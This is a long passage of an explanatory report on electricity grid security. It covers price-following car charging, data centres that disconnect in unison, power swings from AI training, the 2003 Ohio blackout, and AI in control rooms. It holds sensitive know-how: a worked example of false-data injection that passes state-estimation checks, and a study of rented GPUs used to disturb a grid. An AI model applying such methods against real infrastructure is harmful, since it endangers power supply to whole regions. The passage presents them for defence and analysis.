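Energy Systems Catapult's study also looked at what happens when prices respond to the software that follows them. Altabev and Haben interviewed 25 people from government, regulators, network companies, universities and businesses, including aggregators and charging firms. They drew two scenarios from the interviews and their own reading. The first concerns car charging. Its 2 per cent figure comes from REV, so it is not an independent estimate.

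In the second scenario, a local network company publishes a schedule of prices to steer demand away from busy hours. Several aggregators use software to find the cheapest period, and all move their customers' demand into it. This overloads the network, so the company, perhaps also using software, raises the price for that period and lowers it for others. The aggregators then move the demand to the new cheapest period and overload the network again, even though each program is doing what its owner wants.

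Altabev and Haben describe this loop but do not model it. They give a real example of a similar loop from Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' programs each set a price based on the other's, one slightly higher and the other slightly lower. Over a few days, the price of a biology book about flies rose from its usual $35 to $23,698,655.93. In the electricity loop, demand would swing back and forth rather than climb without limit.

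An example with invented numbers shows what makes the loop settle or continue. Suppose customers have 1 GW of flexible demand that they can shift between two periods, A and B. The network can carry 0.6 GW of it in each period. All the demand starts in period A, and after every round the network company raises the price in the busier period.

| Round | All demand moves: A / B (GW) | A tenth of the demand in the dearer period moves: A / B (GW) |
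|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.41 |

If all the demand moves each time, one period is always 0.4 GW over its limit. If only a tenth moves, both periods are within their limits after five rounds, and demand then hovers around an even split. With these numbers, demand eventually stays within the limits as long as less than a third of it moves each time. The network has enough room in both cases, so whether demand stays within the limits depends on how strongly the software reacts to a change in price.

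The length of a round also matters. If the company and the aggregators exchange prices and plans the day before, they can go through many rounds before any power flows, and a loop that settles by then does no harm. If each round is a day of real consumption, the loop overloads the network every day until it stops. Rounds of a few minutes would be worse, because demand would jump each time.

The most likely damage is also local. Moving 1 GW of demand between two periods overloads cables and transformers, which take time to overheat. It threatens the national grid's frequency only if the demand moves suddenly and reserves can't cover it. The wider cascading faults that Altabev and Haben warn of would require several networks to be overloaded at once, or protection systems to disconnect equipment in a way that overloads the rest.

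*EV Technical Standards for Grid Operation* (2023), written by the consultancy enX for Australia's national market operator, rates the risk of chargers repeatedly switching in response to changing prices as high for 2030. It rates the simpler risk, that price-following chargers all switch at once, as "very high". These ratings rest on interviews, a review of other research and high-level modelling, and enX stresses that the risks remain very uncertain.

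### Random delays and gradual starts

The simplest way to prevent a sudden jump in demand is to make each charger wait a random time before it responds. British regulations that took effect on 30 June 2022 require smart chargers to do this, with a default delay of up to ten minutes whenever they start or change their power. If 3.6 GW of chargers respond to the same price, the delay limits the increase to about 6 MW per second on average, which gives reserves time to respond.

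A delay makes demand rise gradually instead of all at once, and whether the grid can handle the rise depends on how much demand is delayed. The table shows how fast demand would rise, in megawatts per minute.

| Demand following the same price | Spread over 5 minutes | Spread over 10 minutes | Spread over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 GW | 80 | 40 | 13 |
| 3.6 GW | 720 | 360 | 120 |
| 10 GW | 2,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
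| 20 GW | 4,000 | 2,000 | 667 |

For comparison, Sygensys cites an occasion when three cables linking Britain to its neighbours together changed their flows by about 2,050 MW, at up to 275 MW per minute, and frequency moved just outside its operational limits. At that rate, spreading a change over ten minutes is ample for the steps seen in 2022, doubtful for REV's upper figure and far too short for 20 GW. The 20 GW figure is the peak charging demand in some of the 2021 scenarios, and it is an upper bound because Sygensys assumes that all of this demand waits for one cheap period. Keeping such a ramp to 275 MW per minute would take 73 minutes, which is longer than two half-hour price periods.

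enX objects to long delays from the other direction. It concluded that a ramp would have to be "punitive", at around five minutes, to remove the step completely. Australia's wholesale market sets a new price every five minutes, so a charger that took that long to respond would miss much of the price change it was meant to follow. Owners would have less reason to let their cars take part, and the grid would lose flexible demand that it needs.

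The British rule has other gaps. Owners can override the delay, and it does not apply when the car's own timer controls the charging. The government chose ten minutes partly because it thought consumers would accept it, and did not base the figure on a study of what the grid needed. The regulations also set weekday peak hours at 8.00 to 11.00 and 16.00 to 22.00, which Sygensys expects to cause new jumps at 11.00 and 22.00.

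Chargers could instead start at low power and increase it gradually. Total demand would then rise smoothly even if they all started together, but it would rise as fast as it would with a random delay of the same length. Neither method fully controls a sudden stop, because a charger cannot make a car keep drawing power.

Giving customers different cheap hours goes further, since it changes how much demand is waiting at any one time. Britain did this decades ago by using radio signals to switch on storage heaters at different times for different groups of homes. Energy Networks Australia's *Recommendations for Electric Vehicle Integration* suggests a wider choice of tariff times, or random delays, to prevent a second peak when an expensive period ends. But suppliers competing on price will tend to choose the same hours, when wholesale power is cheapest.

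### Booked capacity, safe failures and licences

Aggregators can see from the price when power is cheap, but not how much the network can carry. Altabev and Haben mention an alternative in which aggregators book a volume of capacity at a fixed price. In the illustration above, the company would sell 0.6 GW in the cheaper period and the remaining customers would book 0.4 GW in the other, so aggregators would have no changing price to follow. National Grid ESO has a related idea for the national market, in which aggregators would state how much energy their cars need and by when, and the operator would schedule charging to match wind and solar output. Both methods need reliable forecasts of when people will plug in, and Altabev and Haben say the design of such markets is under-explored.

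Booking does not help if the software fails. Sygensys found that most chargers fall back to immediate charging when they lose contact with their server. In a fully managed system, many cars would be plugged in and waiting at six in the evening, so a failure at an internet provider or cloud company could start them all charging at the worst time. enX rates both such a failure and a faulty software update as very high risks for 2030. A safer charger would keep to its last schedule for a few hours and then start after a random delay. Owners would occasionally find their cars less charged than expected, which is one reason manufacturers prefer immediate charging.

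National Grid ESO's second report also proposes treating a large aggregator's computer failure as an event the grid must survive, as the N-1 rule already does for the failure of a power station. NESO would then have to either know how much load each company could switch and hold enough reserve to cover it, or limit how much load one system controls. This would be a substantial change, because few rules now require charging companies to give the operator any data. The report warns that if one manufacturer's chargers misbehaved, the operator could not find the cause.

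Licences could create that missing obligation. Britain's Energy Act 2023 allows the government to require a licence for companies that control customers' load remotely, and an earlier consultation on such companies drew heavily on REV's findings. A licence could require testing, safe behaviour after a lost connection, and protection against hostile control. Small firms are likely to be the weak point. Altabev and Haben note that large providers must have dedicated links to the national balancing market, while small ones do not need them because of the cost. Many small firms could together control as much load as a large one. A licence for aggregators would also not cover drivers who set a timer in their own car.

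Badly written rules can also cause sudden jumps in power. Sygensys examined a planned requirement for chargers to help the grid when frequency falls, and found that a programmer could comply with two simple switches, one that stops cars charging below 49.5 Hz and another that makes them feed power back at full output below 49 Hz. With the fleets expected in the 2030s, each switch could change the balance of supply and demand by more than 10 GW. This would repeat the mistake of Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, and the remedy is again to make the response gradual.

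### Is managed charging safer overall?

Managed charging makes sudden jumps more likely, but unmanaged charging would raise demand every evening, because most drivers would plug in when they got home. National Grid ESO forecasts that this could add up to 25 GW to the weekday peak, nearly two-thirds of Britain's average demand on the cold November day in 2025 described earlier. Moving the charging to the night removes much of that load from the peak. Letting cars feed power back would lower the peak by another 17 GW in the same forecast.

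The report estimates that managed charging would save about £400 million a year by 2030. It assumes 10 million electric cars, of which 75 per cent take part and save £55 each. The £55 is half the saving an earlier project found, to allow for competition from grid batteries. The estimate uses prices from before the 2022 energy crisis. Its figure of 10 million cars by 2030 also looks optimistic, since there were only about 1 million electric cars on the road in 2024. Fewer cars would reduce the saving and the size of any jump in the same proportion.

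Energy Networks Australia reports that time-of-use charging can help local networks accommodate more electric cars until about 40 per cent of customers have adopted it, after which the second peak becomes a concern. AEMO, Australia's market operator, forecasts in its *Electric Vehicle Data Recommendations Paper* that electric cars will use up to 6.5 TWh a year by 2030 and over 60 TWh by 2050, and it values controllable charging as a way to use surplus renewable power. Altabev and Haben add that automation can prevent human errors, such as choosing the wrong setting.

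National Grid ESO's second report concludes that managed charging would greatly improve security of supply compared with unmanaged charging, provided the systems are robust. The conclusion depends largely on that condition, because a software failure can change the demand of a managed fleet within seconds, whereas an unmanaged peak builds over hours and operators can forecast it. Managed charging is more secure only if chargers fail safely and no single program controls more load than the grid's reserves can cover.

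It is much cheaper to set those rules before people buy the chargers. By 2022, Britain had paid £29 million to change relay settings at 8,845 small generation sites, plus £4.1 million for administration. National Grid ESO's report calls doing the same for more than 10 million chargers "daunting, if not impossible". Remote updates should make this easier for many models, but a faulty update could reach every charger at once through the same channel.

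## Data centres that disconnect or swing together

A data centre concentrates at one site the kind of load that car chargers spread across a region. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW, with some sites of 2 GW already partly running. Even a 300 MW campus equals about 43,000 home chargers of 7 kW each. Data centres can disturb the grid by disconnecting together when their backup systems react to the same fault. They can also disturb it when thousands of chips working on one job raise and lower their power in step, making the site's demand swing.

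### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the line's protection disconnected it in 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then reconnected the line, because many faults on overhead lines are brief. This fault was permanent, so every reconnection caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal six times in 82 seconds.

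| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres protect their servers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over the moment grid voltage drops. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as voltage recovers. A rotary UPS, which runs on a flywheel until a diesel engine starts, usually stays in use until staff switch the load back.

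Some data centres had an extra rule for repeated dips. Typically, three within a minute made the building switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnected it. This is reasonable for a single building, since repeated dips suggest that worse may follow, but many buildings in the area counted the same dips. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres and all disconnected by the customers' own equipment.

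This was a harmful interaction between controllers. The line's controls and the data centres' counters both worked as designed. If the line had stayed off after the second dip, the counters would not have reached three. NERC now advises grid companies to consider voltage-sensitive load when they configure automatic reconnection.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise threatened the grid. The load also returned to grid power smoothly, but NERC warns that a large block of load reconnecting without coordination could cause problems.

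### Why losing load is dangerous

When demand disappears, frequency rises. Governors then cut the output of power stations, but machines already at minimum output cannot go lower, as POWER Magazine points out. Voltage also rises, as it did when load shedding cut demand in Spain.

Frequency rose only slightly in Virginia because the state belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a single synchronised grid covering most of eastern North America. On a British grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, losing 1.5 GW of demand would initially raise frequency by 0.37 Hz per second.

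NERC says planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of load on this scale. In Virginia only one line failed, and an ordinary N-1 study would have shown that the grid could run without it. The study would have missed the load loss unless its model included the settings of equipment inside customers' buildings. NERC now wants grid companies to require such models before connecting large loads.

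Data centres also had no obligation to stay connected through a fault, or "ride through" it, because NERC's mandatory standards did not cover them. Emanuel Bernabeu chairs the operating committee of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. He compares data centres to early wind and solar plants, whose inverters also disconnected during minor faults. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for those inverters in 2019.

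### The same failure at 3,800 MW

Another 1,500 MW disconnected in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. A much larger loss followed at 7.56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service. PJM reports that protection cleared the fault correctly, but 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the combined loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures, and recorded a fall in total demand from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

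Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The second wave is the more worrying part of the 2026 event because it was a short cascade, in which some data centres reacted to a voltage rise that other data centres had caused. In 2024, data centres reacted to voltage dips caused by a faulty line.

The Miami Herald reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has identified at least 26 smaller losses since 2023, involving data centres and cryptocurrency miners. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) presents ERCOT's simulations of faults at 147 points on a model of the 2028 grid, with about 20 GW of large loads. In four groups of sites, a single fault could disconnect between 5,438 and 5,957 MW, well above ERCOT's limit of 3,200 MW.

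These figures describe what the sites could do as they grow. No group was drawing more than 3,200 MW at the time, and *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) confirmed in June that this was still true. ERCOT plans to monitor each group and limit the risk. Some sites could eventually exceed the limit on their own. E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages* reports that a few planned data centres in Texas would each use more than 4,000 MW.

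### Rules to keep data centres connected

By early December 2026, Texas had ride-through rules in force, but PJM's and NERC's were still pending. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains that large sites must stay connected when voltage or frequency briefly leaves its normal value, as long as both remain within set ranges. The rules took effect on 1 August 2026, about three years after ERCOT began work on the problem. Some older sites are exempt, though ERCOT may ask them to use less power at times.

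On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the federal regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. But PJM had said in August that NERC's first set of standards would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expected in 2027.

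PJM is trying to act sooner. In its filing of 16 November, PJM (2026) asked for ride-through rules to begin on 16 January 2027 for computing sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before connecting, while existing ones would have a year. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, so rules introduced in time could cover most of the eventual fleet. However, the rules would not cover smaller sites, and twenty 49 MW sites with the same dip counter could together disconnect nearly 1 GW of load.

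Many sites may be able to comply mostly by changing settings. A battery UPS can already carry the servers through a dip of 66 milliseconds and return them to the grid. Owners with rotary systems that need manual switching may have to make bigger changes.

### Power swings from AI training

Training a large AI model uses thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Each chip works on its share of a calculation, then all of them pause to exchange results before the next round. During the pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by about 80 per cent almost at once, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Such changes largely cancel out in a data centre running many unrelated jobs, but not when the chips are training one model, because they all pause at the same time.

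*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of the swing. An H100 uses 700 W at full power and about 100 W when idle, and the power supply delivers 90 per cent of what it takes from the grid:

swing per chip = (700 − 100) / 0.9 = 667 W

For 100,000 chips, the swing is 67 MW. Measured swings repeat between once a second and once every few tens of seconds.

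A single 67 MW change is trivial for a large grid. A repeated one matters more because grids have natural oscillations, which typically repeat between once a second and once every ten seconds, like the slower one before the Iberian blackout. If a training job has the same rhythm, each cycle can add to the movement left by the last, like well-timed pushes on a swing. Only about 25 MW of the 67 MW acts at the job's basic rhythm, because the load jumps between two levels instead of varying smoothly.

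In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated the effect on two simplified models of North American grids and found that AI training could amplify both local and wide-area oscillations. How far an oscillation grows depends on damping, the grid's tendency to absorb it. Simulations described in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) produced severe oscillations when the grid's own oscillation was already unstable. Good measurements of real sites are scarce, so much of this work uses simplified patterns of demand.

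Sudden changes in power can damage equipment without destabilising the grid. A turbine and its generator share a long shaft that twists slightly under load and has natural frequencies. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that repeated steps in demand can endanger the machine by making the shaft twist back and forth.

### Smoothing the swings

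The simplest remedy is to keep the chips busy. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives GPUs meaningless calculations during the pauses. This removed the swings on a real training cluster, but it wastes electricity. Google changed the software that prepares programs for its own AI chips, and this can reduce swings by 47 per cent.

Hardware can store energy during the pauses and release it when the chips start again. *EasyRider* puts filters and storage in each rack of servers, so demand on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds instead of dropping abruptly by 80 per cent. So far it is a 10 kW prototype.

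Smoothing these swings takes little energy. Suppose the 100,000 chips run at full power for four seconds and pause for one. A battery that kept their demand on the grid constant would have to absorb 53 MW during each pause, but only 15 kWh, less than a third of the capacity of an electric car's battery. It would repeat this cycle more than 17,000 times a day for weeks, so power and wear are harder problems than capacity. An ordinary UPS battery may not be suitable, because it is built to provide a few minutes of emergency supply.

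Grid companies could also write limits on swings into connection agreements. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes proposals that would cap the size of a swing according to how often it repeats. This makes sense because a 25 MW swing is more dangerous when it repeats at the grid's natural rhythm. PJM's November filing covers disconnection, but the company has yet to develop limits on how fast data centres may change their demand.

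### The cloud-account study

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) examined whether someone renting GPUs could disturb a grid by deliberately varying the GPUs' power use. It assumed the attacker was an ordinary paying customer, who, unlike someone attacking through household devices, would not need to break into anything. Articles about the research in July 2026, such as TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*, instead warned that criminals could cause blackouts through hijacked cloud accounts.

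The main simulation used a local grid with 1 MW of demand, about a quarter of it from 1,000 GPUs. Solar panels and similar small sources supplied up to 90 per cent of the power, and all the GPUs varied their demand in perfect synchrony. In the worst case, distortion of the current reached 46.8 per cent, compared with a guideline of 13 per cent, and oscillations grew instead of dying away. The formula for the GPUs' combined demand sometimes falls below zero, which would mean they were feeding power back to the grid, something real GPUs can't do.

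In a separate simulation of the European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2 per cent of demand set off a cascade that disconnected 1,238 lines and 81 per cent of the load. At continental Europe's average demand of about 300 GW, 2 per cent is 6 GW, which is twice the loss European reserves are meant to cover and thousands of times the size of the local grid in the first simulation. The study doesn't show that rented GPUs could cause a disturbance that large.

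Ji and colleagues ran their physical test with six GPUs on an 8 kW bench system and did not test a production system. The power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, though the UPS passed some distortion back towards the grid. The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) says that keeping a real cloud fleet in sync is an unsolved problem, and that the 81 per cent figure comes from one simulation and is not a forecast.

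Neither news article quotes a reply from a cloud provider or grid operator, but The Next Web notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in 2025 that swings from ordinary training could damage grid equipment. Ji and colleagues recommend watching for unusual synchronised workloads and adding filters and energy storage. Much of that equipment would also help against ordinary training swings, so operators have reason to install it even if they doubt the attack. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) examines rented computing spread over several sites and possible defences.

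### How close this comes to a wide blackout

Sudden losses of data-centre load already draw on grid reserves. Virginia's operators have had to correct three in just over two years, and the third was two and a half times the size of the first. Much smaller swings in load could plausibly damage generators or a data centre's own equipment, because the damage depends on the rhythm of the swings as well as their size. The evidence for this comes mainly from engineering analysis and simulation.

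A wide blackout would require the first disconnection to set off others faster than operators and automatic reserves could respond. The second wave of disconnections in July 2026 shows that such a cascade can start, though this one stopped after two rounds. PJM said in August that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts, then told regulators in November that the event had posed "serious threats". Both descriptions are fair, because the grid could have been in danger even though it came through well.

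PJM also had the rest of the Eastern Interconnection to steady its frequency. On a British grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, losing 3.8 GW of demand would make frequency rise at 0.93 Hz per second. If nothing responded, in just over two seconds it would reach 52 Hz, where many generators might disconnect. That could happen only if Britain had several gigawatts of data centres with similarly sensitive settings, all exposed to the same fault. Texas, which also runs a separate grid, has already approved enough capacity in each of its four groups to exceed ERCOT's limit.

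## Control-room software that sees or decides wrongly, from the 2003 blackout to machine learning

When data centres disconnected from the Virginia grid in July 2026, PJM's operators could see the surplus power and corrected it within nine minutes. Operators can correct only the problems their software shows them. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had no working alarms for an hour while the main lines around Cleveland failed one after another. The blackout that followed covered parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people.

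### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a power company, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and a regional body called MISO monitored it and neighbouring grids. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how both organisations lost track of the grid's condition on the same afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

FirstEnergy's alarm program was supposed to alert staff whenever a line disconnected or a reading left its normal range. It stalled shortly after 2.14 p.m. without any warning, and the staff took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Engineers later traced the stall to a rare timing error, in which two parts of the program tried to change the same data at once. At 2.41 the computer running the program failed too. A backup took over with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians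 restarted the main computer at 3.08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't ask the control room about them.

MISO's trouble had begun two hours before FirstEnergy's. Its state estimator, which computes the condition of the whole grid, stopped giving a usable answer at about 12.15 because its model still included a line in Indiana that had disconnected. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs, corrected the model and went to lunch without switching them back on. When someone noticed at about 2.40, another line had disconnected but the model still showed it as working, and the estimator failed again.

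| Local time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving a usable answer |
| 2.14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 3.05 | A 345 kV line disconnects while carrying 44 per cent of its rated load |
| 3.32 | A second disconnects at 88 per cent |
| 3.41 | A third disconnects at 93 per cent |
| 3.42 | FirstEnergy's operators first recognise that something is wrong with their computers |
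| 4.04 | MISO's state estimator is fully working again |
| 4.06 | A fourth 345 kV line disconnects and the cascade begins |
| 4.13 | The cascade is largely over |

The first three lines to fail all sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. With a working estimator, MISO could have seen that the loss of one more major line would overload others, and warned FirstEnergy. Neighbouring operators and customers phoned FirstEnergy about strange readings, but its staff trusted those calls less than their own system, which had raised no alarm.

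At 4.06 a relay treated heavy load and low voltage on the fourth line as a short circuit and disconnected it. Within seven minutes the grid had lost 61,800 MW of demand. The Task Force calculated that cutting about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron beforehand, roughly a fortieth of the demand lost, might have prevented the blackout.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the people and organisations whose decisions had made such failures possible. That is fair for the untrimmed trees and the state estimator that nobody switched back on. It is a little harsh on the operators, who had no way of knowing whether the alarms were silent because the grid was normal or because the software had failed. A second program that sent a test alarm every minute, and rang a bell if the test did not arrive, would have alerted them to the failure.

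### How the software checks its readings

State estimation rests on one equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown condition of the grid, and e is measurement error. H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter should read for any x, calculated from which lines are connected and how they are built. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software looks for the x that best fits them all, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared misfits. The misfits that remain are called residuals. A large residual means that either a meter or H is wrong.

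In Ohio the error was in the model, H. MISO's model included lines that were out of service, so the readings did not fit it and the software could not find an acceptable answer. The check worked as it should, but the manual repair afterwards failed.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that some errors pass the check completely. A small example shows why. Two identical lines run side by side, each actually carrying 100 MW. Meter A measures one line and meter B measures the total, so if each line carries x, A should read x and B 2x. The best-fitting estimate of x is (A + 2B) / 5.

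| Case | A (MW) | B (MW) | Estimated flow per line (MW) | Residual at A | Residual at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small errors | 101 | 199 | 99.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| A reads 30 too high | 131 | 199 | 105.8 | 25.2 | −12.6 |
| A reads 30 too high, B reads 60 too high | 131 | 259 | 129.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The last row has the largest error and the same residuals as the first. The added errors, 30 and 60, are exactly what the two meters would have shown if each line had carried another 30 MW. In general, if someone adds Hc to the readings, where c is any false change in the grid's condition, the estimate moves from x to x + c and the residuals stay as they were:

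(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx

No publicly known blackout has come from this kind of manipulation, which would be hard to carry out on a real grid. An attacker would need to know H, which changes whenever a line goes in or out of service, and would need to alter every meter that could contradict the false picture, which can be a lot of meters. The algebra also assumes a simplified, linear model of power flow, so an error designed for it leaves some trace in the fuller models that many control rooms use.

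Independent measurements defeat this attack. Suppose a third meter, which the attacker cannot reach, sits on one of the lines and reads 100 MW. The estimate becomes 124.8 MW, the third meter's residual is −24.8 MW, and the data fail the check. A grid operator only has to protect a set of meters that could determine all of x on its own, because any false change to x would then conflict with at least one protected reading.

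Accidents can produce the same kind of error without anyone needing to know about the grid. If a faulty data converter makes every reading 30 per cent too high, or all the readings freeze at noon, they still agree with one another. Residuals measure whether the data are consistent, so they can fail to reveal a fault that the readings share. The reversed meters that Bell heard about in Britain are easier to detect, since scattered sign errors are inconsistent with nearby readings.

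### Controllers that learn by trial

Staff use state estimation to see what is happening on the grid, and then they or another program decide what to do. One option is to change the grid's layout. Power divides among parallel paths according to their electrical properties, so opening one line or splitting a substation in two can move flow off an overloaded line without paying any power station to change its output. Choosing a layout is difficult because twenty switches with two positions each can form more than a million, and operators tend to rely on a few that they know.

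Reinforcement learning is a way of searching such a space. A program observes a simulated grid, tries an action and receives a score, perhaps for keeping every line within its limit. Over many simulated days, it comes to favour the actions that scored well. It ends up with a rule that no person wrote and that is hard to interpret.

RTE, the French transmission operator, and its partners tested this idea in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which began in 2019. Programs managed a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A line that stayed overloaded disconnected, and the run ended if the grid could no longer supply its customers. One of the two contests in 2020 used a grid of 36 substations, where an opponent kept disconnecting lines without warning. The other used a grid of 118 substations and tested programs with different shares of renewable generation. Many of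 the stronger entries relied only partly on machine learning. They left the grid alone until a line neared its limit, then tried a short list of moves in the simulator before choosing one.

These tests were useful, but a simulator that moves in five-minute steps does not model inertia or relays that act within a second. The final collapse in Spain would have fitted inside one step. A program could win such a contest without being tested on the kind of failure that has caused recent blackouts.

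More realistic training is limited by a shortage of available data. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects AI to be particularly helpful in the electricity sector because the sector is "replete with data". Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a set of slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, lists a lack of training data as an obstacle because confidentiality agreements cover the data. Both can be right, since data can be plentiful but confidential. Choi also lists extreme cases on which no AI has ever trained. That problem would remain even if every company shared its archive, because a well-run grid has very few blackouts to learn from.

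Engineers can simulate disasters that are missing from the training data. The *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) by Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, imagines creating the "world's most experienced control room operator" by training on real operations and on simulated extremes such as the Iberian blackout. The proposal is sensible but limited, because investigators never established why many of the plants in that blackout disconnected. A simulation has to assume causes for those disconnections, and the controller will learn from those assumptions even if they are wrong.

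Learned controllers can also fail when the grid differs from the one they trained on, much as MISO's estimator did when lines went out of service. They are sensitive to their inputs in ways that are hard to predict. Under a written rule such as "reduce output by 40 per cent per hertz", a small measurement error changes output only slightly, but it may cause a neural network to take a completely different action.

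### What control rooms use AI for now

For her interim plan, Yu gathered about 80 survey responses from technology firms, research organisations, utilities and network companies, and interviewed more than 40 experts. The respondents reported using AI to help operate the grid, maintain equipment, plan new connections and run markets. People who answer a survey on AI are more likely than most to use it, so the responses are evidence that these uses exist, but not of how common they are. Yu calls the use of AI "partial rather than systemic". She says risk-based operation, decentralised control and autonomy are neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world.

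Forecasting is the clearest working example. Open Climate Fix, a British start-up, combines weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar readings to forecast solar output for NESO. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), this has halved the errors in NESO's solar forecasts and saves £30 million a year in reserve costs. Power Technology describes a cautious way to introduce such tools, running an AI model beside the older ones and having people review any large differences. During one heatwave, an older model needed major corrections, while the AI model had predicted the unusual demand.

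NESO wants to go further with its Volta programme, which its *Annual NIA Summary 2024/25* presents as a way to "revolutionise" the control room. One part, the Grand Optimiser, is meant to link several models that work on different timescales and improve the instructions NESO sends to power stations and batteries. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) reports that the number of these instructions rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. If that is a monthly total, as seems likely, the control room was issuing one about every 13 seconds.

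Language models have so far been used mostly as assistants. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* uses AI agents to run the separate simulations that engineers now set up by hand, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies has developed a control-room aid called eGridGPT. *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu, 2026), by another Argonne team, applies agents to the American queue for grid connections, where more than 2,060 GW of generation and storage was waiting at the end of 2025. A project in the queue takes about five years to go from request to operation, which leaves a long time to find an agent's mistake. That is one reason planning is a better place to start than live control.

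Direct control by AI is more advanced outside the control room. The British government lists managing electric car charging among AI's present uses, and a charging program switches real load without a dispatcher's approval. The government worries that private firms will adopt AI faster than grid operators do. A large aggregator could then influence a local network that the network company, with its older tools, cannot fully observe, though the company would still be answerable for any resulting power cut.

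### The Yu review

Yu's full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, appeared on 8 September 2026. One of its four groups of recommendations concerns "clear governance for increasing autonomy", and another aims to speed up the use of proven AI tools. According to Xinhua, the review recommends a national centre to test AI tools and help introduce them across the network. The review treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In her interim plan, Yu described autonomy as letting software carry out certain grid functions "within defined parameters and safety frameworks", and warned that autonomy without such frameworks creates new risks.

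The more radical proposal is to operate the grid by estimated risk by 2035 and to plan it that way by 2036. Today's N-1 rule protects against a fixed list of failures whatever the weather. Two lines that each fail once a year on average will both fail in the same hour about once in 9,000 years, if the failures are independent. In a storm that makes each failure 1,000 times more likely, the low end of the range Bell cites, both would fail in about one hour out of 80. A fixed rule therefore has to spend too much on calm days or protect too little on stormy ones. Software that kept the probabilities up to date could do better at both.

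It would do worse if the probabilities were wrong. NESO's published estimate of the chance of a deep fall in frequency roughly tripled between two of Ofgem's letters, even though it came from a slow, closely examined process. An operator who has cut reserves because of a bad estimate has less to draw on when an unexpected fault occurs. The N-1 rule is crude, but it doesn't depend on estimates of how likely a fault is.

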